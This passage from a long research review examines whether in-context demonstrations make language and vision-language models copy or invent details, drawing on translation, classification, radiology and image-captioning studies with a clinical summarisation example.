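The three terms, which add up to 0.64, are the probabilities of the three ways to give the right answer. The person can remember both the item and its source (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40), remember only the item and guess A (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20), or fail to recognise the item and guess that it is old and came from A (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04).

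If she becomes more inclined to guess A, so that *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the middle term becomes 0.28 and the total 0.72. Although her memory hasn't changed, her source accuracy for items from A seems to have improved by 8 points.

The bias shows up in the items from B, which she wrongly assigns to A with probability D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg. This probability rises from 0.24 to 0.32. Subtracting it from her score on items from A gives 0.40 both before and after the change, because the guessing terms cancel, leaving Dd. The swap test uses the same kind of subtraction to remove a model's background fabrications. The new items are needed to separate D from d. In the 1990 model, people call new items old with probability b, so comparing this rate with the rate for old items gives D. The calculation assumes that people remember A and B equally well.

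Berres and colleagues point out that simpler scores mix these processes. One common score is the proportion of correctly recognised items that people assign to the right source, averaged over the two sources. Here it is 0.73 with or without the bias, because averaging cancels the preference for A. But the score still includes lucky guesses, so it is well above the true source memory of 0.5.

Guesses also depend on what an item says. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, showed 122 students 80 statements about products, half labelled as advertisements and half as coming from an independent testing foundation. Each source had equal numbers of believable and unbelievable statements. After a ten-minute distraction, the students saw the same statements mixed with 80 new ones. They had largely forgotten the labels and tended to attribute the unbelievable statements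 to advertising. If all the unbelievable statements had been labelled as advertisements, this guessing would have looked like good memory.

### Asking a model for its sources

The clinic could ask the model whether a detail came from the current note, a demonstration or neither. If 90% of the details in the test came from the current note, a model that always gave that answer would be right 90% of the time without distinguishing the sources.

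Correcting for this would take a test like Bell and colleagues' experiment. The clinic would need details from the current note, details from demonstrations, and details absent from the prompt. It would have to rotate details between these roles, so that penicillin is sometimes in the current note, sometimes in a demonstration and sometimes absent. Otherwise the model could do well by choosing whichever source seemed most plausible for a patient with a chest infection. Each question should also go in a fresh copy of the prompt, so that the model can't draw on its earlier answers.

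With enough answers, the clinic could estimate the same five parameters. D would measure how well the model distinguishes details in the prompt from new ones, and d how well it then identifies which part of the prompt a detail came from. D may be close to 1, because the model still has the whole prompt available, and *a* would then account for most of the guessing.

Even a high value of d would not rule out leakage, because the model, like the people who offered old ideas as new, might identify the right source only when asked. The clinic would therefore need to ask about the details that leaked in its swap test as well as details it chose for the purpose.

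## Do more examples raise fabrication in text-only tasks?

The clinic could answer this question by running the swap test with three, ten and thirty demonstrations and counting how many planted details appear in the summaries. None of the text-only studies described here did that. Most either tracked whether material from the prompt appeared in the answer without varying the number of demonstrations, or varied the number and scored only whether the answers were right. Many of the results date from 2022 to 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models.

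### Good translations that demonstrations ruined

The most direct evidence comes from translation. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*, Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two of Meta's early LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, to translate between English and five other languages. They then gave the models each test sentence twice, once with no examples and once with five randomly chosen sentences and their translations.

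In the cases where the two results differed most, some good translations turned into fabrications when demonstrations were added. One English sentence said that Chinese people and other Asians in Britain and the United States had reported more racist abuse. Without demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter model translated it correctly into Portuguese. With five demonstrations, it wrote that schools in Turkmenistan had extended their holidays on 6 April. That sentence may well have come from one of the demonstrations, but readers can't check because the published example doesn't include them.

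The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. They counted a hallucination whenever a model's translation of a sentence scored above 30 without demonstrations and below 3 with them. They compared models whose fine-tuning included demonstrations with models whose fine-tuning didn't.

| Model | Law | Customer service chat | Medical | COVID-19 texts | General text |
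|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, trained without demonstrations | 2.70% | 1.80% | 1.09% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| 7 billion, trained with them | 0.05% | 0.23% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| 13 billion, trained without demonstrations | 0.48% | 0.51% | 0.29% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 13 billion, trained with them | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |

The worst rate, for legal text, is about one sentence in 37, but the count includes only total collapses. A translation that copied one wrong name from a demonstration would keep most of its BLEU score and would not be counted, even though this error is much closer to the false penicillin allergy.

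Only some of the collapses were leakage. Alves and colleagues say the models commonly copied from the prompt, sometimes from a demonstration and sometimes from the sentence they were supposed to translate. Other outputs repeated one character over and over or were in the wrong language. The researchers didn't count how many failures were of each kind.

Fine-tuning with demonstrations in the prompt stopped the copying, although a few hallucinations remained. The choice of training demonstrations may matter. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes a stress test in which the prompt pairs a paraphrase of the current input with another example's answer. Models fine-tuned with similar examples in their prompts copied answers more blindly than models fine-tuned with contrasting ones. Copying also declined during training with random examples. This fits the translation result, because Alves and colleagues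 picked their training demonstrations at random.

The demonstrations also helped in some cases, such as when a model was writing in the wrong language. In a German legal text about animal feed, a model left the abbreviation "GVO" untranslated without demonstrations but correctly wrote "GMOs", for genetically modified organisms, with them. Alves and colleagues think the model picked up this specialist knowledge from the demonstrations. The hallucination rates don't count such improvements, so they don't measure the net effect of adding demonstrations. They also don't show a trend, because they cover only zero and five demonstrations.

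### Ideas that leak from an unrelated sentence

Words in a prompt can influence an answer without being copied into it. The koala prompt, which led GPT-4o to name eucalyptus leaves as a man's favourite food, was one of 109 that Gonen and colleagues wrote by hand. They ran these on three GPT models and ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, sampling ten answers at each of several randomness settings. Every model's Leak-Rate was well above the 50% expected by chance, ranging from 61.2% to 85.5% depending on the model and the similarity measure.

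Unrelated details in a prompt could leak into the answer. When GPT-3.5 was told that a man was a postman, it gave his favourite song as "Signed, Sealed, Delivered". A small Llama 2 model was told that John liked tigers, and said his father was working as a tiger in a zoo. Even the literal meaning of an idiom could leak. One prompt said that a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak, and that she stayed at home the next day with an injury. When GPT-4o had to name the injured part of her body, it chose the ankle.

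More capable models did not reliably leak less. GPT-4o leaked more than GPT-4 on all three similarity measures. Llama models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally chat with, leaked more than those without that training. Among the Llama 2 models without instruction training, the largest leaked more than the smallest on two measures and less on the third. Smilga later found that smaller models leaked less overall, though some medium-sized models leaked more than larger ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

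Leakage does not seem to come only from the model building a coherent picture of one person, in which a man who likes koalas might also try their food. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation with 246 prompts, each written in three versions. The first used "he" throughout, the second used the same name in both sentences, and the third used different names, as in the prompt that mentions Henry's koalas and then asks about Michael. If this were the only cause, leakage should have disappeared in the third version, but four of the nine models leaked more when the names differed than when they matched.

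Their experiments on gender stereotypes suggest that it still matters somewhat whether a concept is linked to the person. Models were more likely to call someone female if the person had shopped at a cosmetics store than if the person had only walked past one. Averaged over all the stereotyped concepts, a concept that was only present in the scene produced 73% of the shift it produced when the person engaged with it.

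This is a concern for clinical use, because a prompt writer might expect a model to keep facts about different patients apart if the prompt clearly identifies the patient each fact belongs to. But the prompts were only two short sentences long, and eight of the nine models were small open ones (the ninth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash). Chen and colleagues kept the prompts short because the other words in a longer text could also influence the answer, and they leave longer prompts to future work. They also didn't test whether two or ten irrelevant facts cause more leakage than one.

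### Demonstrations that change an unrelated answer

Unlike the koala sentence, the examples Abram (2026) used in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* were demonstrations, and they had nothing to do with the final question. Each prompt contained five requests to think of a number, each with an answer supplied, followed by a request to choose 20 historical or fictional figures for a dinner party. Abram counted how many guests were criminals, authoritarian rulers or otherwise dark figures.

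The number sets included arbitrary numbers (such as 284 and 517), lucky numbers (such as 7 and 777), numbers associated with emergencies and crime (such as 911), codes that extremists use, and several others. A baseline prompt had no demonstrations, and a further control replaced the numbers with nonsense strings such as "blarn" and "trivok". Abram ran every condition 100 times on three Anthropic models, shuffling the order of the answers each time.

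The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose much the same guests regardless of the numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose darker guests in every condition with demonstrations, even after lucky numbers. After the extremist codes, a few of its lists consisted entirely of Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three, also shifted towards darker guests, but a quarter to half as far as Sonnet, and it produced no lists made up entirely of Nazi leaders.

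With the nonsense strings, by contrast, Sonnet ignored the dinner party in about 40% of its responses and produced more nonsense. Abram takes this as evidence of two influences, one from the form of the demonstrations and one from their meaning. The layout of the prompt may have contributed to the influence of form. A single heading, "Example:", stood above the five demonstrations, and nothing marked where they ended and the real question began, so Sonnet could easily have treated the dinner party as another item in the series.

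The two influences are hard to separate in the other results, because Abram measured the shift towards dark guests relative to the prompt with no demonstrations. If arbitrary numbers also made Sonnet's guests darker, part of the shift after the extremist codes must come from having demonstrations at all. Comparing the codes with the arbitrary numbers would be closer to a swap test, since only the numbers would change. The lists of Nazi leaders are the best sign that meaning mattered, but there were only a few.

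Abram concludes that susceptibility increases with capability, because a smaller model may lack the cultural associations the effect depends on. Three models from one company are weak evidence for this, particularly as Opus, the most capable, shifted less than the middle one. Abram suggests that Opus either recognised the numbers as irrelevant or had stronger safety training that blocked the worst answers.

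Where the meaning of the numbers influenced the guest list, the result shows that demonstrations can affect the content of an answer in fairly recent models, even when the demonstrations are for a different task. This isn't leakage in the strict sense, because the numbers themselves don't appear in the list, and a list of imaginary guests contains no factual claims about an input. It is more like the experiment in which students who had seen creatures with fangs drew creatures with horns.

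Abram's experiment, which always used five demonstrations, was a response to earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who had tried up to 256 on GPT-4o. Their demonstrations came from a dataset of insecure code. Fine-tuning a model on that dataset makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, but using the same material as demonstrations in a prompt did not. Abram used a different model and different material, so the two results don't conflict, but a large number of demonstrations isn't enough by itself to cause the effect.

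### Copied labels

The best evidence on what makes copying stronger comes from studies of classification, although the model copies only a label in these studies. The oldest result comes from a 2022 test in which Lyu and colleagues added a duplicate of the current product review to the prompt's examples. When the duplicate had the wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 74% of the time. With ordinary examples, GPT-J judged about 84% of these reviews correctly, so it should have given the wrong label only about 16% of the time if it had ignored the duplicate.

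A demonstration doesn't have to be identical to the current review to have this effect. In another test on the same product reviews, the researchers gave GPT-J 16 demonstrations with random labels. When the texts were also random, the model scored 77.8, compared with 73.2 with no demonstrations. When the texts were the ones most similar to the current review, it scored only 62.1. The model seems to have followed the random labels more when they were attached to similar texts. A second method of getting the model's answer gave much noisier results.

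Similar demonstrations are therefore risky when their answers don't apply to the current input. In classification the answers usually do apply, since similar reviews tend to deserve the same label. Two patients with the same infection often need similar clinical summaries, but one patient's allergies are almost no help in predicting the other's.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, seem at first to contradict the result with the duplicate. Their prompts contained ten labelled sentences from film reviews, with the sentence to be labelled included among them either once or four times. The labels were normal, reversed (so that "negative" meant positive) or arbitrary. A model that looked up the repeated sentence and copied its label would have been right every time.

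A single copy improved the models' accuracy on reversed and arbitrary labels, though not to 100%, and made no difference with normal labels, where accuracy was already high. With four copies, the models reached 100% under all three kinds of labels.

The two studies are compatible. Lyu and colleagues' models didn't copy every time either, and Kossen and colleagues tested whether copying was perfect, which is a stricter test than whether it was common. The increase from one copy to four is the most relevant result on the number of examples, because it clearly made copying more reliable. But the four demonstrations were identical, including their answers. The nearest clinical equivalent would be a prompt with four chest infection cases in which every patient was allergic to penicillin. Thirty varied patients might have a very different effect.

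Kossen and colleagues also found that labels have more influence as demonstrations accumulate. Min and colleagues had reported that random labels lowered accuracy by at most a few points, but they used 16 demonstrations and mostly smaller models. With 140 demonstrations, the largest Llama 2 model lost about 35 points on the film reviews when all the labels were random. Its accuracy stayed fairly steady until about 60% of the labels were random, apparently because the correct labels outweighed the others.

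It isn't clear whether other examples counteract a stray fact in the same way. Two of the clinic's three demonstrations include "no known allergies", which might make the model less likely to mention penicillin, or might teach it that every summary ends with a definite statement about allergies. Kossen and colleagues measured the probabilities that models gave to a fixed set of labels and did not have the models write free text.

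### Accuracy that falls with too many demonstrations

In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested on seven models whether too many demonstrations make a model worse, which they call "over-prompting". The models sorted software requirements into functional ones, which describe something the software does, such as sending a receipt, and non-functional ones, which describe a quality such as speed or security. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 160, choosing those worded most like the requirement being sorted.

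On the larger of their two collections, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 demonstrations and then slowly got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral 7B kept improving. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, declined from the start. When the models had to choose among a dozen finer categories, the two Llama models and Gemma dropped sharply. The GPT models showed no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 was still improving between 120 and 160 demonstrations.

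The decline is real for some models, but it isn't a rise in what the clinic would call fabrication, which is adding invented details. A model that calls a non-functional requirement functional has chosen the wrong one of two permitted answers, as it would if it confused the clinic's "urgent" and "routine" labels.

The wrong answers also don't show that the model copied from a demonstration, since it may just perform poorly on long prompts. On the smaller collection, Llama 3.2 3B either labeled everything functional or answered at random once it had more than 20 demonstrations, which looks more like confusion than like copying any one of them. Tang and colleagues also picked the most similar demonstrations first, so each increase in number added less relevant ones. The decline could therefore come from the demonstrations' quality as well as their quantity.

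### Tasks where demonstrations helped

Demonstrations made models more accurate in some medical tests. *Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) is a set of hallucination tests built from medical exams in several countries and from PubMed, a database of medical research. In some tests, the model has to judge a suggested answer to an exam question, or notice that the right answer is missing from the options. In others, it has to recall the title of a research article from its identification number, or the link to an article from its title.

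On a sample of these questions, GPT-3.5 was right 7.31% of the time without demonstrations. Its accuracy rose as the researchers added demonstrations, with smaller gains after the third. The demonstrations may have caused a few errors, but if so, they prevented more than they caused.

Many of the errors these tests catch are a different problem from leakage. A model that makes up an article's title is filling a gap in what it learned in training, and a demonstration can help by showing what kind of answer the test expects. The clinic's model, by contrast, is given today's note and needs to keep other patients' details out of its answer. Pal and colleagues scored only whether answers were right, so their results can't be used to tell whether any wrong answers came from the demonstrations.

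Summaries of radiology reports are a much closer match. A radiologist first describes what a scan shows, in a section called "Findings", and then writes a short conclusion called the "Impression". In *Improving Expert Radiology Report Summarization by Prompting Large Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and Rios (2024) had three small open models write the Impression from the Findings. They put up to 32 demonstrations in a prompt, using both the text and the chest X-ray to choose ones similar to the current case. Their prompt, like the WangLab team's, was therefore full of details from similar patients.

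The researchers compared the models' conclusions with the radiologists' using several measures. One gives higher scores for agreement on which abnormalities are present, and another gives higher scores for agreement on a wider range of observations and the body parts they concern.

| Model | Abnormalities, no demonstrations | Abnormalities, with demonstrations | Observations, no demonstrations | Observations, with demonstrations |
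|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 64.98 | 67.00 | 18.34 | 26.90 |
| Starling 7B | 64.63 | 66.76 | 17.93 | 25.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.65 | 65.72 | 23.56 | 30.13 |

All three models agreed with the radiologists much better on the wider range of observations with demonstrations. On abnormalities, two improved by about 2 points and Llama 3 declined slightly. The pattern was similar on reports from another hospital, where Llama 3 fell from 68.76 to 66.49 on abnormalities and the other two improved a little. Llama 3 did better, at 68.64 and 71.91, when Zhao and colleagues added plain-language summaries to the demonstrations and had the model write one before its conclusion.

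Neither score separates inventing something from leaving something out. Both are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's findings that are correct) and recall (the share of the radiologist's findings that the model includes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the radiologist lists pneumonia and fluid around the lung. A summary that mentions only the pneumonia has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A summary that mentions both and adds two invented problems has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both have an F1 of 0.67, though the second could lead to treatment for conditions the patient doesn't have. Demonstrations could therefore raise the score by reducing omissions while adding some false findings. Testing this would require checking how often the abnormalities that the models wrongly reported appeared in the similar patients' reports,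 compared with reports that weren't in the prompt.

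## Do more examples raise fabrication when models describe images?

The scores for the radiology summaries combined invented findings with missed ones. CHAIR, the usual measure for image captions, counts only inventions, so it measures fabrication more directly. Shukor and colleagues used it in 2023 on ten vision-language models with 3 to 80 billion weights. The models are now several generations old, so their error rates are out of date, but the study varied the number of demonstrations more systematically than most.

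### Counting invented objects

The models belonged to two families, OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, both open versions of Flamingo. Shukor and colleagues had them caption 5,000 photographs from the MSCOCO collection after 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations, each a random photograph with a human caption. They ran every test three times with different demonstrations and averaged the results. The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one invented object. In the last two columns, each demonstration also listed the objects in its photograph.

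| Model | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 4, with object lists | 32, with object lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo v1 9B | 13.5 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| OpenFlamingo v2 9B | 5.0 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| IDEFICS 9B | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| IDEFICS 9B, trained to follow instructions | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The percentage of captions with an invented object rose clearly only in OpenFlamingo v2, from 5.0% to 9.0%. It changed by less than a point in the other three models. The 80-billion-weight models, which the table leaves out, also showed a smaller increase than the small ones. As examples were added, OpenFlamingo v2's captions also became more like human ones. Their score on CIDEr, which measures overlap in words and phrases with human captions and gives more weight to distinctive ones, rose from 87 to 100.

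Longer captions can't fully explain the rise in fabrication in OpenFlamingo v2, because the share of mentioned objects that were invented also went up, from 4.2% to 6.7%.

Shukor and colleagues also found fewer invented objects with four demonstrations than in their zero-shot test. But their zero-shot prompt, following the practice of Flamingo's developers, included two example captions without the photographs. With that prompt, 31.4% of the captions written by the model IDEFICS mentioned an invented object, compared with 5.0% when the prompt had no examples. With four demonstrations the rate was 9.4%, lower than with the two captions but nearly double the rate with no examples. However, the captions IDEFICS wrote without examples were much less like human ones, so some of the difference may come from style.

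Two captions without photographs give a model objects to mention but no image to connect them to, so some of the invented objects may well have leaked from the captions. Shukor and colleagues did not check, in this test or the main ones, whether the invented objects had appeared in the demonstrations. This would have been easy to check because the demonstrations were chosen at random, so any given object would have appeared in some prompts and not in others.

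The object lists were meant to encourage the models to describe only what they had recognised. They reduced inventions in OpenFlamingo v1 and the basic IDEFICS model, but increased them in OpenFlamingo v2. In the instruction-trained IDEFICS model, they increased inventions with four demonstrations and made almost no difference with 32. Telling OpenFlamingo v1 not to mention absent objects raised the share of its captions with invented objects by 1 to 2 percentage points.

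*MIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler task, in which models saw 4 to 16 demonstrations of the task and then had to say whether a named object was in a photograph. Two instruction-trained models from the IDEFICS family improved slightly with more demonstrations, and the others got worse. Liu and colleagues had already excluded most open models from this part of the benchmark because they did worse with more demonstrations on all four of its tasks. But accuracy on these yes-or-no questions, like the radiology scores, counts omissions as errors as well as fabrications.

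### Captions borrowed from other photographs

In *Exploring Diverse In-Context Configurations for Image Captioning* (2023), Yang, Wu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a swap test on images. They gave an early version of OpenFlamingo five human captions, all written for a single photograph unrelated to the one it had to describe. They varied only the images attached to these false captions, using copies of the photograph to be described, photographs that looked similar to it, or random photographs. The table gives the CIDEr scores of the model's answers.

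| Images with the false captions | Match with human captions of the current photograph | Match with the false captions |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the current photograph | 6.7 | 192.2 |
| Similar photographs | 12.8 | 180.7 |
| Random photographs | 58.5 | 54.8 |

When the demonstrations used the current photograph, the model mostly repeated the false captions. This is arguably reasonable, since the prompt had paired that photograph with that description five times. The result is harder to defend when the demonstrations used similar photographs, because the model's answers matched the false captions almost as closely even though the images were different. Yang and colleagues found that these answers tended to blend details from the demonstrations with details from the current photograph.

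Content leaked even from demonstrations with random photographs. The model's answers matched the false captions with a score of 54.8, which is high compared with the 6.7 in the first row. That 6.7 is roughly how well captions of unrelated photographs match by chance, because nearly all of the model's answers there described an unrelated scene. Two of the published answers from the random-photograph condition mention "wooden chairs", which Yang and colleagues attribute to the captions in the demonstrations.

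This is good evidence of leakage, but the prompts were unusual. All five captions described the same scene, so each prompt repeated the same false information five times, and copying becomes more reliable when demonstrations repeat an answer, as Kossen and colleagues found with labels. In an ordinary prompt, the captions differ and each accurately describes its own photograph. The experiment also always used five demonstrations, so it did not test the effect of adding more.

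Yang and colleagues did vary the number of examples in other tests that compared human captions with faulty ones. The faulty captions came from a captioning model they had trained only briefly. It named the main objects but made grammatical mistakes. These are the CIDEr scores for a newer and smaller model, OpenFlamingo v2 3B.

| Captions in the demonstrations | Photographs in the demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
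|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Random | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| Human | Similar to the current one | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| Faulty | Random | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| Faulty | Similar to the current one | 84.7 | 76.5 |

In the newer version of OpenFlamingo, more demonstrations helped in every case except when faulty captions came with similar photographs. That fits the idea that a model borrows more from a demonstration that resembles the current input. The older version fits this idea less well, because with faulty captions its score fell by 9 points with random photographs and by only 4 with similar ones. In both versions, adding demonstrations with faulty captions could make the model's own captions worse.

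The high scores when the examples are similar photographs with human captions don't rule out leaks. Photographs of two kitchens usually have a lot in common, so a model that borrows from one to describe the other will often be right. It will be wrong when it borrows something that only the example kitchen has, such as a dog. One invented dog would barely lower the CIDEr score of a caption that otherwise reads like a human one.

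### When two photographs share a prompt

A model can also attribute the contents of one image to another when it has no example captions to copy. Liu and colleagues showed this with 500 questions about whether an object was in a photograph, where the right answer was always no. They then added a second photograph that did contain the object and asked again.

Accuracy fell from 87–92% to 25–32% in three models designed for one image at a time (mPLUG-Owl2, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5). Mantis, a model designed for several images, dropped only from 91.2% to 83.6%. The first three models mostly answered yes rather than guessing at random, which would have been right about half the time.

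Even so, Liu and colleagues needed a control in which the second photograph did not contain the object. Any extra photograph might make these models more likely to answer yes, which could explain part of the drop. A model with little training on multiple images may also be unable to tell which photograph the question is about. Mantis's much smaller drop suggests that training makes a large difference, though the models differ in other ways too.

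Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*. Their prompts contained no demonstrations, and they use "leakage" more broadly than it is used here, to mean any mixing of content between images. In one example, the model had to choose a caption for a photograph of yellow tulips. The options described the tulips, the red roses in another photograph, or both ("yellow tulips and red roses"). The model chose the correct caption when it saw only the tulips, but chose the merged one when it saw both photographs.

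In another example, changing the second photograph from blue irises to sunflowers changed the model's wrong answer from tulips and irises to tulips and sunflowers. Nothing else in the prompt had changed, so the second photograph must have supplied the false detail. But a single published case can't show how often this happens.

Park and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of images. The two images in each pair differ only slightly, which probably makes them easier to mix up than ordinary photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B strongly favoured the right caption when it saw one image. When it saw both, it could hardly distinguish the three captions, giving each a probability of about a third. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B also chose the merged caption more often with two images than with one.

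The newest of the three, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose the merged caption less often when it saw both images, but its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 76.7%. If it always chose one of the three captions, it must have picked the other image's caption at least 8.6 percentage points more often. In these extra errors, the model either attached the other image's content to the wrong picture or lost track of which picture it had to describe, rather than blending the two.

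Park and colleagues also measured how similar the models' internal representations of different images were, on a scale where identical representations score 1. Processing the images together instead of separately raised the average similarity from 0.340 to 0.366 in Qwen3-VL-8B. It made almost no difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.336 separately and 0.335 together), even though that model's answers had shifted towards the merged captions. This similarity therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will mix up its answers. Hiding the other images behind random noise reduced the errors in most tests, which supports the view that the content of those images caused at least some of the errors.

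### Wrong labels after a single demonstration

Rostami found the largest effect of adding demonstrations, but in classification rather than image description. The small model Qwen2-VL-2B had to sort photographs into four classes, including cats, birds and airplanes. The demonstrations were correctly labeled photographs of the same kinds of things.

The model was right 94% of the time without demonstrations but only 43% of the time with one. Accuracy rose to 61% with two, then fell to 44% with 16 and 38% with 64. All its answers were valid class names, so its errors were wrong labels, such as calling an airplane a bird, rather than garbled output.

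The copy rate, the share of answers that repeat the most recent label, helps explain what happened. It was 83% after one demonstration, and between about 35% and 42% with more. The most recent label is right for about a quarter of the photographs by chance, so whenever the copy rate is above 25%,

highest possible accuracy = 1.25 − copy rate

With a copy rate of 83%, the model's accuracy can be at most 42%, almost exactly what Rostami measured. Copying the demonstration's label therefore accounts for nearly all of the model's errors after one demonstration.

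Rostami applies the same explanation to larger numbers of demonstrations, but it works less well there. With a copy rate of 35% to 42%, the model could still have been right 83% to 90% of the time, but it was right only 44% to 61%. Most of the errors were not copies of the last label and may have been copies of earlier labels or misjudgements.

The effect varied greatly between models. Eight of the 11 open models Rostami tested lost some accuracy on this task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 96%, while Llama 3.2 11B, a larger model, fell from 84% to 24%. LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B fell from 72% to 4% with eight demonstrations, but by then most of its outputs weren't valid labels.

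Rostami also tested four commercial models. Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 held up well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, dropped from 88% to 12% with four demonstrations and then partly recovered. These figures come from a single run on 24 to 40 photographs. The drop is too large for the small sample to explain, but we can't tell from one run how much it depended on the particular demonstrations.

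Rostami thinks demonstrations do harm when they compete with something the model has already learned. Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes sorting simple geometric shapes, and it could learn arbitrary words as labels for the photographs. But the competition would have to be unusual, because the labels in the harmful demonstrations were correct and agreed with what the model had already learned.

None of these errors has to be leakage, since a model that wrongly answers "bird" is still choosing a permitted label, as with the clinic's "urgent". Most of the decline in Qwen2-VL-2B's performance came with the first demonstration, so the result is stronger evidence that demonstrations can be harmful than that each additional one makes things worse.

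Rostami's tests with open-ended questions come closer to the clinic's problem. On a standard set of questions about photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 70% with no demonstrations to 62% with 16, while the larger Qwen2-VL-7B went from 72% to 74%. Some of the wrong answers look like leaks. A related model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correctly read a book's title as "Revoltez-vous!" without demonstrations, but answered "Harry Potter" with eight. It also read a temperature of 32°C as 10°C. "Harry Potter" could have come from another book cover in the prompt or from the training data, where that title must be far more common. Readers can't tell which, because the published examples leave out the demonstrations.

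### Format errors that look like failures to learn

In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that vision-language models mostly imitate the surface features of demonstrations instead of learning the task. They had OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2 answer short questions about photographs. When the demonstrations came from the same collection as the questions, OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily as more were added. When they came from a different collection of similar questions, accuracy usually rose very little or not at all.

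Demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the current question worked better than random ones when they came from the same collection, but worse when they came from the other collection. Huang and colleagues also found cases in which a model repeated an answer from a demonstration, but they present these as illustrations and don't count them.

Some of the apparent errors were correct answers. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so OpenFlamingo lost credit for a correct two-word answer when the expected answer was one word. Demonstrations teach the models an answer format, which matches the expected one if they come from the same collection but may differ if they come from another. Changes in accuracy may therefore reflect how the models phrased their answers as much as what they recognized in the photographs.

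A comparison using models trained to write out their reasoning supports this explanation. Ordinary demonstrations give only the answer, which conflicts with the format these models learned in training. LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning version of Llama 3.2 11B, scored 91.5% on a set of science questions with one such demonstration and 84.8% with eight. When Huang and colleagues added written reasoning to the demonstrations, the score fell much less, from 92.8% to 90.5%. On a harder set of questions, going from one to four demonstrations lowered the model's score by 11 points without the reasoning and about 2 points with it.

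The mismatch in format seems to have done more harm than copied facts, at least in this model. Adding reasoning to the demonstrations removed much of the decline, even though it made them longer and so added material that could leak. The score of VL-Rethinker-7B, another reasoning model, changed by less than a point on the science questions with either kind of demonstration.

Huang and colleagues then tested models with up to 72 billion weights, as well as Google's Gemini 2.0, and concluded that the number of demonstrations generally made little difference. They take this as a sign that the models don't use the demonstrations properly. The result also counts against the idea that fabrication rises steadily with every added example, since a large rise should have lowered accuracy.

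### When more demonstrations help

Some models do learn from demonstrations. When Rostami replaced the class names with arbitrary words, Qwen2-VL-7B could only guess at first and was right 32% of the time. Its accuracy did not improve with the first two demonstrations, but then rose steadily to 80% with 16. The four commercial models, including Sonnet 4.5, reached 50% to 89% with eight demonstrations.

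The gains can continue well beyond that. Rostami reports that in many-shot tests by Jiang and colleagues, the accuracy of leading closed models rose by about the same amount each time the number of demonstrations doubled. Some of their accuracy curves dipped before they rose, as Sonnet 4.5's did, so a test that stops at four or eight demonstrations could measure a model when its accuracy is lowest. But when Rostami gave Qwen2-VL-2B up to 64 demonstrations, its accuracy never returned to the level it had without any.

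These gains are in accuracy, and a model can choose the right class more often while still adding false details to its descriptions. A result from Shukor and colleagues bears more directly on fabrication. They asked models questions about photographs, and about 22% of the questions were unrelated to the photograph and so had no answer. The correct response to these was the keyword "doesnotapply", and any other answer was made up.

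They scored how well the models recognised the unanswerable questions with F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the number of demonstrations rose from four to 32, OpenFlamingo v2 9B improved from 28 to 56 and IDEFICS 9B from 32 to 67. So with more demonstrations, OpenFlamingo v2 invented more objects in captions but got better at declining to answer questions that had no answer.

Part of this improvement is probably just the model learning the keyword. If 22% of the demonstrations are unanswerable questions, a random set of four has a 37% chance of containing none, which leaves the model with no example of "doesnotapply" to follow. With 32 demonstrations, that almost never happens. But the model also got better at applying the keyword to the right questions.

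The two results may differ because an unanswerable question paired with its keyword shows a model what to do when something is missing, while a caption only shows it which things to mention. The clinic's three demonstrations were like the captions, since none showed the model what to write when a note didn't mention allergies.

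## Why would adding examples make leakage more likely?

In the image studies, adding demonstrations nearly doubled one model's rate of captions with invented objects and left other models' rates almost unchanged. An explanation of leakage should therefore predict when it happens and which details it affects. Demonstrations may draw attention away from the current input, or they may give a model's copying circuits more to copy. The model may also be making a reasonable inference from what the demonstrations have in common. All three could happen in the same answer, but they predict different errors.

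### Attention spreads over more items

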